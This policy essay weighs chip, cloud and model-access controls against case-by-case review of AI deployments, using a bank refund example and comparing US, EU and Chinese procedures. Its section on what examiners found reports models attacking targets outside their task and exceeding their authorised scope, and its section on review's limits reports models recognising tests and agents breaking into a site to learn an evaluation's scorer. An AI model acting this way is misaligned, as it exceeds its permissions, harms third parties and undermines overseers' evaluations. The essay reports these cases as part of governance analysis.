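# Can controls on computing power and model access replace case-by-case review of AI deployments?

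## What would be given up, and what would replace it?

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use, whether for the public, for one customer or inside the company that built it. Governments can try to keep deployments safe by having officials or independent assessors examine models and systems one at a time. They can also set rules at the points that many deployments have to pass through: the sale of advanced chips, the data centres that rent out computing power, the accounts through which customers reach powerful models, and shared records of who has built or run what. There are far fewer of these points than there are deployments, so if controls there prevented enough harm, governments could perhaps stop examining systems individually and save themselves and the industry a good deal of time and money.

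Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Both use compute, the processing power behind AI, which people measure in chips or in operations (FLOP). Most companies that want to use a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer over the internet and pay for the answers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it.

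### A bank, a rented model and a disputed payment

A bank might rent a frontier model to work on disputed payments. If a customer disputes a card payment for a sofa that never arrived, the bank may ask for a chargeback, which CommBank's *The dispute process* defines as a request to reverse a disputed card transaction that qualifies under the rules of card schemes such as Visa and Mastercard. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*). iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities* reports that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, then still using GPT-4, said at a briefing that it handled about 15,000 disputed payments out of 20 million a day.

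Banks have begun to hand some payment disputes to AI. The German online bank N26 described its automated chargeback process at an Amazon cloud conference in Hamburg, and *A German Online Bank Improved Payment Trouble SLA from 48% to 85%* (Konishi, 2026) reports how often the bank met its service target before and after the change. Suppose a US bank does something similar with a rented model, letting it read account records and issue or refuse refunds. Who could step in before the first refund goes out?

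The chip seller could, for a start. US export rules limit where advanced AI chips may go, and since 19 November 2026 they also cover remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China or other listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's power, calculated as its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at roughly 16,000 units each,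 based on a figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). None of this affects the US bank. The supplier has to find out who owns the data centre's customers, but has no reason to ask about refunds.

The operator of the data centre knows rather more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, conclude that operators can probably tell whether a workload is training or inference, and how much compute it consumes, mostly from billing and technical data they already hold. Without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot currently verify what data went into a model or whether anyone ran a particular safety evaluation on it. Our bank is also a step further away than that. It rents a model, not chips, so the operator's customer is the developer, and the disputes work is a thin stream somewhere in the developer's inference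 traffic. (Heim and colleagues leave services that sell access to ready-made models outside their definition of a compute provider.)

The model account is the first point at which anyone deals with the bank as a bank. The developer can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, verifying who the customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it intends to do. It can also use access gating, which limits a model, or its riskier functions, to vetted users. A licensed bank should pass most of these checks. But if the bank chooses an open-weight model, it needs no account with the developer. Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven* describes how Capital One built Chat Concierge, a tool for shoppers on car-dealership websites, by adapting Meta's Llama models with its own data. A bank that did the same for disputes could run everything on its own servers, and the developer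 could not cut it off by closing an account.

A government might also require the bank or the developer to enter the disputes system in a registry, a shared record of models, systems, chips, customers or incidents that regulators or companies can consult. A supervisor could learn from the entry that the system exists, which model it runs on and whom to call when it fails. Somebody would still have to examine the system itself to find out whether the refunds are correct.

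In US banking, case-by-case review would fall to examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and of agents that act on their own. (The framework calls all this "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI.) National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists what examiners may consider: how serious and how reversible a decision is, how much autonomy and what permissions the system has, how sensitive its data are, whether anyone can trace its outputs, and whether the model comes from an outside vendor. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, with payment bots that act on their own in the top one, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for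 Reviewing AI* (2026). The OCC does not count a person who just clicks "approve" as real oversight. It also wants examiners to ask whether vendors must warn the bank before changing how their AI works, which matters a great deal when the bank rents its model.

But the framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. The OCC's April 2026 guidance on model risk management, OCC (2026), covers the bank's own validation and monitoring, including of vendor products, but it expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out. So neither the framework nor the guidance requires the bank to show its disputes system to anyone before launch, although the bank's ordinary legal duties to customers still apply. How much a government gives up by dropping review depends on how much review it had, which may not be much here.

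### Review and the perimeter

Case-by-case review is the examination of one AI model or system, by a regulator or an assessor, before or as a condition of its release or use. The term covers two different activities. Review of a model, such as the voluntary US review of frontier models, examines what the model could do in anyone's hands, for example helping someone break into a computer network. Review of a use examines one system in its setting, such as a model with specific permissions deciding refunds for a particular company's customers. The model behind the disputes system might pass a rigorous model review and still reject valid claims from people who write poor English, because reviewers testing for hacking skills would not have looked for that problem.

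A perimeter control is a rule that applies at a point many deployments must pass through and doesn't require judging each one. The three kinds are compute controls (chips and cloud), model access controls (accounts and vetting) and registries. Compute controls often use a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations of training compute, an example also found in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

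Export lawyers use "case-by-case review" to mean something different. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a presumption of denial with "case-by-case review" for applications to ship certain chips to China and Macau (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers Nvidia's H200 and other chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials check whether US customers have enough supply, whether total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within half of what US customers have received, whether the buyer screens its remote users, and whether an independent laboratory will confirm the chips' specifications before they leave. They don't examine any AI model or its purpose, so this is a perimeter control, even though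 it works through individual licence decisions.

### Replace, reduce or support

People who favour perimeter controls may be claiming that the controls can replace review, reduce how much of it is needed, or only support it. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, but they are easy to confuse because people tend to introduce all three with the same facts about chips and cloud computing.

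Replacement is the most demanding possibility, because it means that a government could stop examining models and systems without losing any protection. *LLM Harms* (2025) expresses the hope behind it, that governing computing power can indirectly govern what models can do and the risk of deploying them. But under the scheme it describes, developers would have to register and obtain a licence for any training run above a certain size, say 10^26 operations, and the regulator could demand a risk assessment before granting the licence. This is still a review, though it happens earlier and covers fewer systems, because somebody has to read the assessment and decide.

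A more modest idea is that perimeter controls can reduce the amount of review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments would use compute thresholds to sort systems. Training beyond a "risky threshold" would bring closer scrutiny and model evaluations, while low-risk runs would go ahead without delay. This approach depends on how well the threshold identifies the systems that need attention. It may do so reasonably well for model review, since more training compute has tended to mean more capability. But in the bank's case, I can see no similar link between training compute and the need to review how the model is used. The rented model might well be over the threshold and have been evaluated without anyone having considered refunds.

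Heim and colleagues claim even less. They offer cloud oversight as a complement to the rules on AI developers, not a substitute, with cloud companies acting as securers, record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers. Some of their examples show why this limited claim is justified. A cloud company might check that a frontier system has an adequate licence or certification, or refuse to run one that lacks it. But another body must first issue the licence, presumably after some review. If a government abolished that step, the cloud company could still count operations and check identities, but it would have no basis for the licence check.

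### The case for the trade, and the case against

The perimeter is attractive first because it has few chokepoints. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the argument that officials can find, withhold and count compute in ways they cannot with model capabilities and training data. A few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips. Each cloud provider serves many AI companies and can identify the large users, much as banks screen customers for money laundering. Heim and colleagues note that there are far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks.

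Replacing case-by-case review would also save time and money. According to Anthropic's *Customer story* about the bank N26, the bank launches AI implementations in one to two weeks with Claude, Anthropic's model. The vendor's figure is probably optimistic, but even if the true time were several times longer, a two-month official review could take as long as the work it was reviewing. A serious review also has to be repeated when the vendor changes the model. Checking a chip buyer or an account holder takes time and money too, but one check can cover many later uses.

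Replacing case-by-case review could also reduce official discretion. A business can work out in advance whether a data centre gives restricted companies more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance. The OCC tells examiners to use judgement about each bank's size, complexity and particular uses, and companies may reasonably fear that this judgement will be inconsistent. But perimeter controls can also leave room for discretion. Under the January chip rule, officials approve or deny each licence as they see fit.

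A simple objection to these controls is that harm depends on what people use a system for, and where. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Two banks could also rent the same model from the same developer, which runs it in the same data centre, with one using it to tidy up internal memos and the other letting it refuse refunds. Ownership checks, chip counts and the model's training compute would not distinguish the two uses. A developer that asked about intended use might learn of the difference, but it would have to take the bank's word for it or examine the system, which would amount to case-by-case review.

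Controls on computing power and model access may also not work well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that developers can now distil models, training a small model to imitate a large one, and that the small model can run on local or private hardware, where central oversight is less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that existing policies assume, without demonstrating it, that hardware controls are technically feasible.

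I suspect much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Heim and colleagues consider only frontier systems that could have dangerous capabilities. If the fear is that a model will help a criminal group attack a power grid, denying that group the model, and the chips to build another, deals with much of the problem. The OCC is worried about banks that get fees, credit decisions and payments wrong. In the disputes case, the chips are legal, the customer is legitimate and the account is in good order. If someone loses the price of a sofa, the cause will be what the bank allowed the model to decide.

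## What does case-by-case review do?

An examiner who reviewed the bank's disputes system before launch would do several jobs. If a government gives up such reviews, each of those jobs will go undone unless something else does it.

Reviewers' most basic job is to find out what a model can do. Developers train a frontier model and then see what it has learned, so someone has to look for abilities that nobody planned, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Reviewers also test safeguards, because one that seems sound as designed can fail the first time someone tries to get around it. These safeguards include classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers), refusals the developer has trained into the model, and limits on the tools the model can use.

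A reviewer may also judge whether a system fits its use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a permit for each deployment, which it describes by six components: the model, its data, the actions the system can take, the arrangements for human oversight, the technical controls (including a way to shut it down) and the intended use. The bank that tidies memos and the bank that refuses refunds use the same model, but their systems differ in the actions they can take, their intended use and probably their human oversight. Under Saparning's scheme, an authority would score each deployment on five dimensions and approve it only if the lowest score cleared a threshold for that country and field. The scoring needs work because one dimension is risk, defined as the probability and severity of harm, so a dangerous system would clear the threshold on that dimension unless the scale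 were reversed.

Review can also give defenders time to prepare. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks will want to fix their own software before criminals get hold of the model. Review can establish who is responsible, too, by recording what the developer claimed, who checked it and who accepted the remaining risk. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, when something goes wrong, such a record lets a company using the model tell whether it set the system up incorrectly or the model had a problem that nobody could have foreseen.

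The United States, the European Union and China have each set up some form of review, and each covers only part of this work.

### The United States: 30 days, if the developer agrees

Before Executive Order 14409, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave security agencies the leading role.

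The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build the process. They had to develop a classified benchmark to test a model's advanced cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model in development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

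The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The public release comes later, and the order sets no length for the stage in between.

The government cannot use this process to stop a release. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and developers can decline to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) finds no penalties in the order but warns that companies outside the framework could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The administration also has powers that don't come from the order. Homeland Security News Wire mentions export controls that the administration applied to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which suggests that officials who dislike what they find in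 a review may respond with a perimeter control.

Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order* that the order's benchmark could signal a move away from the compute thresholds that the federal government used before. With a compute threshold, officials can use training records to identify which models need attention. With a capability threshold, somebody has to test each model to see whether it crosses the threshold, so the sorting is already a small review.

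Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models, which do not yet match the best American models. If so, the review leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw once copies have spread. The White House has not published the framework, so few people can check this.

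### The argument over secrecy

The White House told the companies at the August briefing that it would not publish the framework, and it did not answer when Semafor asked why (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that companies need not disclose whether they take part and that nobody has to release the results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the public knows that this model was reviewed but not what the reviewers found.

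In September more than two dozen organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the White House's AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) requests the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions. The signatories are concerned partly about democracy, since Congress is considering its own AI rules without having seen the administration's. They also worry about competition. If only the largest companies know what the reviewers are looking for, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage, and the large companies may end up shaping their own rules. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials did not brief might also decline to take part because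 they know too little about the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing".

Most of the arguments for keeping the review secret have come from outside the White House. A Semafor columnist argues that critics misunderstand the review's purpose. Since nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe, the columnist sees the review as a way to give the US government a head start on what is coming, including new means of cyber attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. Another argument, which applies to any exam, is that a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer.

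These arguments justify keeping the test questions and some of the results secret. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the definition of a covered model or the steps of the procedure, and Homeland Security News Wire makes roughly this distinction when it calls for targeted restrictions. Secrecy also hinders some jobs of review more than others. Officials can learn about a model's capabilities and warn power grid operators without telling anyone else. But they can hardly assign responsibility in secret, because a bank that rents the model cannot find out whether anyone reviewed it, what they tested for, or what they found.

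The courts have not settled the dispute. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued in early September to enforce a freedom-of-information request (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Within days the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

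### The European Union: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act starts from the use of a system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Another group consists of AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, which already need certification. (Separate duties apply to the developers of large general-purpose models.)

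Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider, usually the company that developed it, has to carry out a conformity assessment. The provider manages the risks, checks the data, tests the system for accuracy and robustness, designs it so that people can oversee it, and documents all this in a technical file. Under Article 43, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider itself confirms that the file and its quality controls meet the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, in most cases, enters the system in an EU database, all without an official having read the file.

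The Act requires an outside assessor, which it calls a notified body, mainly for biometric systems whose provider has not fully followed official technical standards (or for which no such standards exist) and for products whose own safety laws already require an outside check. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. For everything else, the Act relies on enforcement after release. National authorities can demand the technical file, order changes, or have a system withdrawn, and breaches of the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Act sets no waiting period for self-assessment, so it takes as long as the provider needs.

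None of this is binding yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. There is therefore no record of how well the procedure works, and perimeter controls can only be compared with European review as planned.

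Unlike the American review, the plan requires a company to consider one system in one kind of setting and to put a name on the declaration. A bank that used AI to score loan applicants would also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results. These requirements probably wouldn't apply to our disputes system, because Annex III covers assessments of creditworthiness and doesn't mention refunds. Data protection law may cover some of the systems that Annex III leaves out. Levi and colleagues note that authorities in the EU and the UK may expect a company to consult them before deployment if its own assessment finds that a high risk to individuals remains.

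Saparning criticizes conformity assessments as "document-based and episodic" and says compliance is hard to verify once a system is on the market. The criticism has some merit. A careful provider will learn a lot from writing the assessment file, but a careless one can write a similar file, and an authority may not read either until somebody has been hurt.

### China: permission before a public launch

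China's procedure gives officials the most power before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators interpret this requirement broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

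The company first does an assessment itself or hires someone to do it. Technical requirements from 2024, which a national standard has since followed, give an idea of what this involves. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a list it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything. The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its test questions, blocked keywords, data labelling rules and terms of service. If the provincial office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the national administration, which decides and publishes the names of the services that pass. By the end of March 2025 it had listed 346. A company that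 builds on a model already on the list can usually go through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

This is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company must complete it before it can lawfully open its service to the public. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), that his firm failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

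Much of this is political censorship, and a government without that aim would have little use for many of the questions. But the procedure is the clearest example of officials checking safeguards before release, with measurable pass marks and the power to refuse approval. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank that used a model internally to recommend which refunds to refuse would not have to go through this process. The 2024 requirements also mainly cover the content a model generates, and a system that issues payments can do harm even if none of that content is objectionable.

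### What examiners found in two models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. On 28 September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. In a fully simulated environment, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

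The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The result therefore shows how the model tends to behave without an important safeguard, as could happen if the safeguard fails or somebody steals the weights. It doesn't show how often customers will see such behaviour.

No perimeter control could have produced this finding. The chips were legal, the company training the model was well known, and the testers had permission to use it. A record of the training compute might have led officials to expect a more capable model than Sol, but it would not have shown that the model would go after targets nobody had given it. Vetting customers wouldn't have helped either, since the behaviour did not depend on a user with bad intentions.

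OpenAI then found a related problem in the next version. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent that handles refunds for a bank also has an authorised scope, which might cover disputes under a certain amount and exclude changes to customers' addresses. The bank would want to know whether the model stays within those limits.

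Both cases could be used to argue for dropping official review. AISI had no power to hold Astra back, and it published its results more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling the model out on 3 September. In the GPT-6.1 case, the developer did the testing and made the decision without a regulator ordering it to. Companies might go on testing like this if governments relied entirely on perimeter controls. But those controls would then depend on companies continuing to examine models, and a company under more commercial pressure than OpenAI was in September might decide differently.

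### Where review falls short

A test before release works only if the model behaves during the test as it will afterwards. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Models have improved considerably since then, and there is little reason to think they have become worse at this. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will behave better during it, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. Bad behaviour, such as Astra's, is harder to dismiss.

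A model may also try to work out how a test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. So a test can cause harm in the outside world, and a model that learns how the scoring works may score well without having the quality the testers wanted to measure.

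Even a sound result goes out of date. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. The ordinary changes that software companies make every week fall between those two cases. The bank's vendor may update the model, or the bank may raise the refund limit from $50 to $500 or connect the system to another database. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, argue that risks now arise across tools and organisational processes as well as in a model's individual outputs, which suggests that a change of permissions can matter as much as a new model. New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and meant to release its successor in October. At that pace, a 30-day review of each version would be under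 way about half the time or more. Saparning would let authorities suspend or revoke a permit when an incident or an update changes the assessment, but somebody would still have to notice the change.

There are also few people who can do the work. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, so other researchers can no longer learn from its work or find its mistakes. Officials told it to stop while the administration put the June order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins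 In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

More money would only partly help, because the methods are immature. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when the task is booking a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, but it may have done so and still made a serious mistake along the way. An assessor will find that mistake only by reading through every step, which would take a long time for a disputes system with thousands of cases. The shortage extends beyond the United States. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. Companies can hire private assessors, and the signatories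 of a White House accord have agreed to engage external auditors by the end of December (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but the Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and dismiss them.

Case-by-case review can also delay deployment, which was the main point of contention when officials drafted the June order. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, and the final text allowed 30 days. David Sacks, an investor who was advising the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hold back innovation.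 Delay would also affect people who could benefit from the model. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software is also good at helping a hospital find flaws in its own systems, and the hospital would go without that help while it waited.

For defenders, though, the wait is a benefit of review because it gives them time to fix flaws. The order tries to balance this benefit against the drawbacks of waiting by giving trusted partners early access and setting up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can find software flaws and distribute fixes. Whether 30 days is the right length depends on how fast a rural hospital or a community bank can install those fixes once it has them. The order caps the access period at 30 days regardless of how many flaws a model uncovers.

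## When can one safeguard stand in for another?

Even a slow, short-staffed review may be worth keeping if it prevents harm that no other safeguard would. Before dropping it, a government needs to compare how much harm would occur with and without it.

### Counting the harm that gets through

Sort the possible harms into classes and take one class at a time. Let w be the harm to expect in a year with no safeguards at all, which is the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, added up. The perimeter stops a share p of this harm, and review stops a share r of whatever gets past the perimeter. Residual harm, the expected harm that remains after all safeguards have acted, is then

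w(1 − p)(1 − r)

Now suppose the government drops review and tightens the perimeter, which stops a larger share, p′. Residual harm becomes w(1 − p′). The swap is neutral if

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

and people are worse off if p′ is any lower. The right-hand side is the same as p + r(1 − p). In other words, the perimeter has to keep stopping everything it stopped before and also stop as much as the reviewers used to catch.

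Two examples with invented numbers show how much the effect of the same safeguards can differ between classes of harm. Class A is hostile large-scale training, in which a group tries to get enough computing power to train a model for cyber attacks. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 100 units a year. The perimeter stops 60% of it, and review stops half of the rest. Class B is a harmful screening tool at an approved firm. An employer with legal chips and a vetted account uses AI to sort job applications, and the tool wrongly rejects older applicants. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 40 units a year. The perimeter stops none of it, and review again stops half.

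Tighter rules on chips and accounts raise the perimeter's share to 90% for class A, above the 80% needed to make up for the loss of review. For class B, they raise it to 5%, below the 50% needed. Stricter identity checks only confirm what was already clear, that the employer is a real company with honest owners.

| Residual harm (invented units) | Class A | Class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 40 | 140 |
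| Original perimeter, review of both | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Tighter perimeter, no review | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Tighter perimeter for A, review kept for B | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Dropping review for both classes raises the total from 40 to 48, while dropping it for class A alone lowers the total to 30. The last row leaves class B as it was. If the tighter perimeter also stops its 5% there, the total is 29. An official who looked only at the perimeter's overall record could easily miss this, because the share of all harm it stops rises from 43% to 66%.

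The improvement in class A comes from the tighter perimeter, not from dropping review. If the government tightened the perimeter and kept reviewing class A, residual harm in that class would be 5 units a year. Review of class A prevented 20 units a year before the change and would prevent only 5 after it, so it may no longer be worth its cost.

Dropping review saves reviewers' salaries and developers' paperwork, and it spares people the losses of waiting for a useful system. If these savings total more than 5 units for class A, the government should drop that review. For class B, they would have to exceed 18 or 19 units. The tighter perimeter has its own burdens, which fall mostly on legitimate chip buyers and account holders.

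### What breaks the sum

Multiplying miss rates comes from security engineering, where people call layered safeguards "defence in depth". AI companies have adopted the idea, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that multiplying miss rates works only if the layers fail independently.

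Safeguards often don't fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in code written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. This could matter for AI governance if the companies that vet customers and the officials who review systems both come to rely on similar models to read the material they assess.

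A perimeter made of several checks has the same weakness. Suppose a chip seller, a cloud company and a model developer each miss 40% of hostile groups. If they fail independently, all three miss only 6.4%, and the perimeter stops nearly 94%. But if a quarter of the groups use front companies with forged ownership papers good enough to fool all three, the perimeter can't stop more than 75%, which is below the 80% that class A needs. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for guardrails on high-impact generative AI, proves that the chance of every layer failing can't fall below the probability of a shared failure, even if layers are added or improved. Lowering that limit requires removing the shared cause, for instance by having one of the three check ownership from a different source.

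Shared weaknesses can also make review less valuable than it looks. In the formula, r is the share of projects getting past the perimeter that reviewers then stop, which may be quite different from their success rate on ordinary cases. If reviewers catch half of all class A projects, but only the clumsy ones that the chip rules stop anyway, then r is zero and dropping review loses nothing. If the half they catch includes every project that gets past the chip rules, then r is 1 and only a perfect perimeter could replace review.

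People also adapt to controls. An estimate of p′ usually comes from the attempts people make today, but a hostile group that fails to buy chips will look for another way to get computing power. In the example, the tighter perimeter stops 90% of class A harm. If more than one in nine of those stopped attempts later succeeds by another route, the share of harm stopped falls below 80% and the swap does more harm than good. The employer in class B has no reason to evade the checks because they don't get in its way.

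The sum doesn't capture irreversible harm well because w is an average. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 units counts the same as a certain loss of 100, although a society might recover from losing 100 every year but never from losing 10,000. Compensation can't fully repair such harm either. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that where victims can get only partial compensation, as with death or serious injury, the best policy may combine safety rules with liability. If the perimeter were the only safeguard, a government would learn of a mistake too late to correct it. That is a reason to keep a second safeguard against the worst outcomes even where dropping it would be better on average.

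The main practical difficulty is the lack of good figures for p and r. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". A chip regulator can count the licences it refused, but not the hostile groups that got their chips anyway or those that its rules deterred from applying. Small errors can reverse the answer. If review of class A stopped 80% of the remainder instead of 50%, the perimeter would have to reach 92%, and the assumed 90% would no longer be enough. Similar substitutions in other fields offer some evidence, and inspecting a random sample of deployments would offer more.

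### Liability and regulation

Since the 1980s, economists have studied a related choice: whether a government should make dangerous businesses follow safety rules in advance or make them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors in that choice: whether the authorities or the businesses know more about the risk, whether a business could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

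*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows formally how the first three work. The more a company spends on care, the less likely an accident becomes. The ideal amount minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm, so companies that could do more harm should spend more.

Liability alone gives a company too little reason to take care because the company considers only what it expects to pay if harm occurs. That amount is q × min(h, y), where q is the chance of a lawsuit if harm occurs, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. A company that could do $10 million of damage, has $2 million in assets and has a 50% chance of being sued will take only as much care as if it were certain to pay for $1 million of harm.

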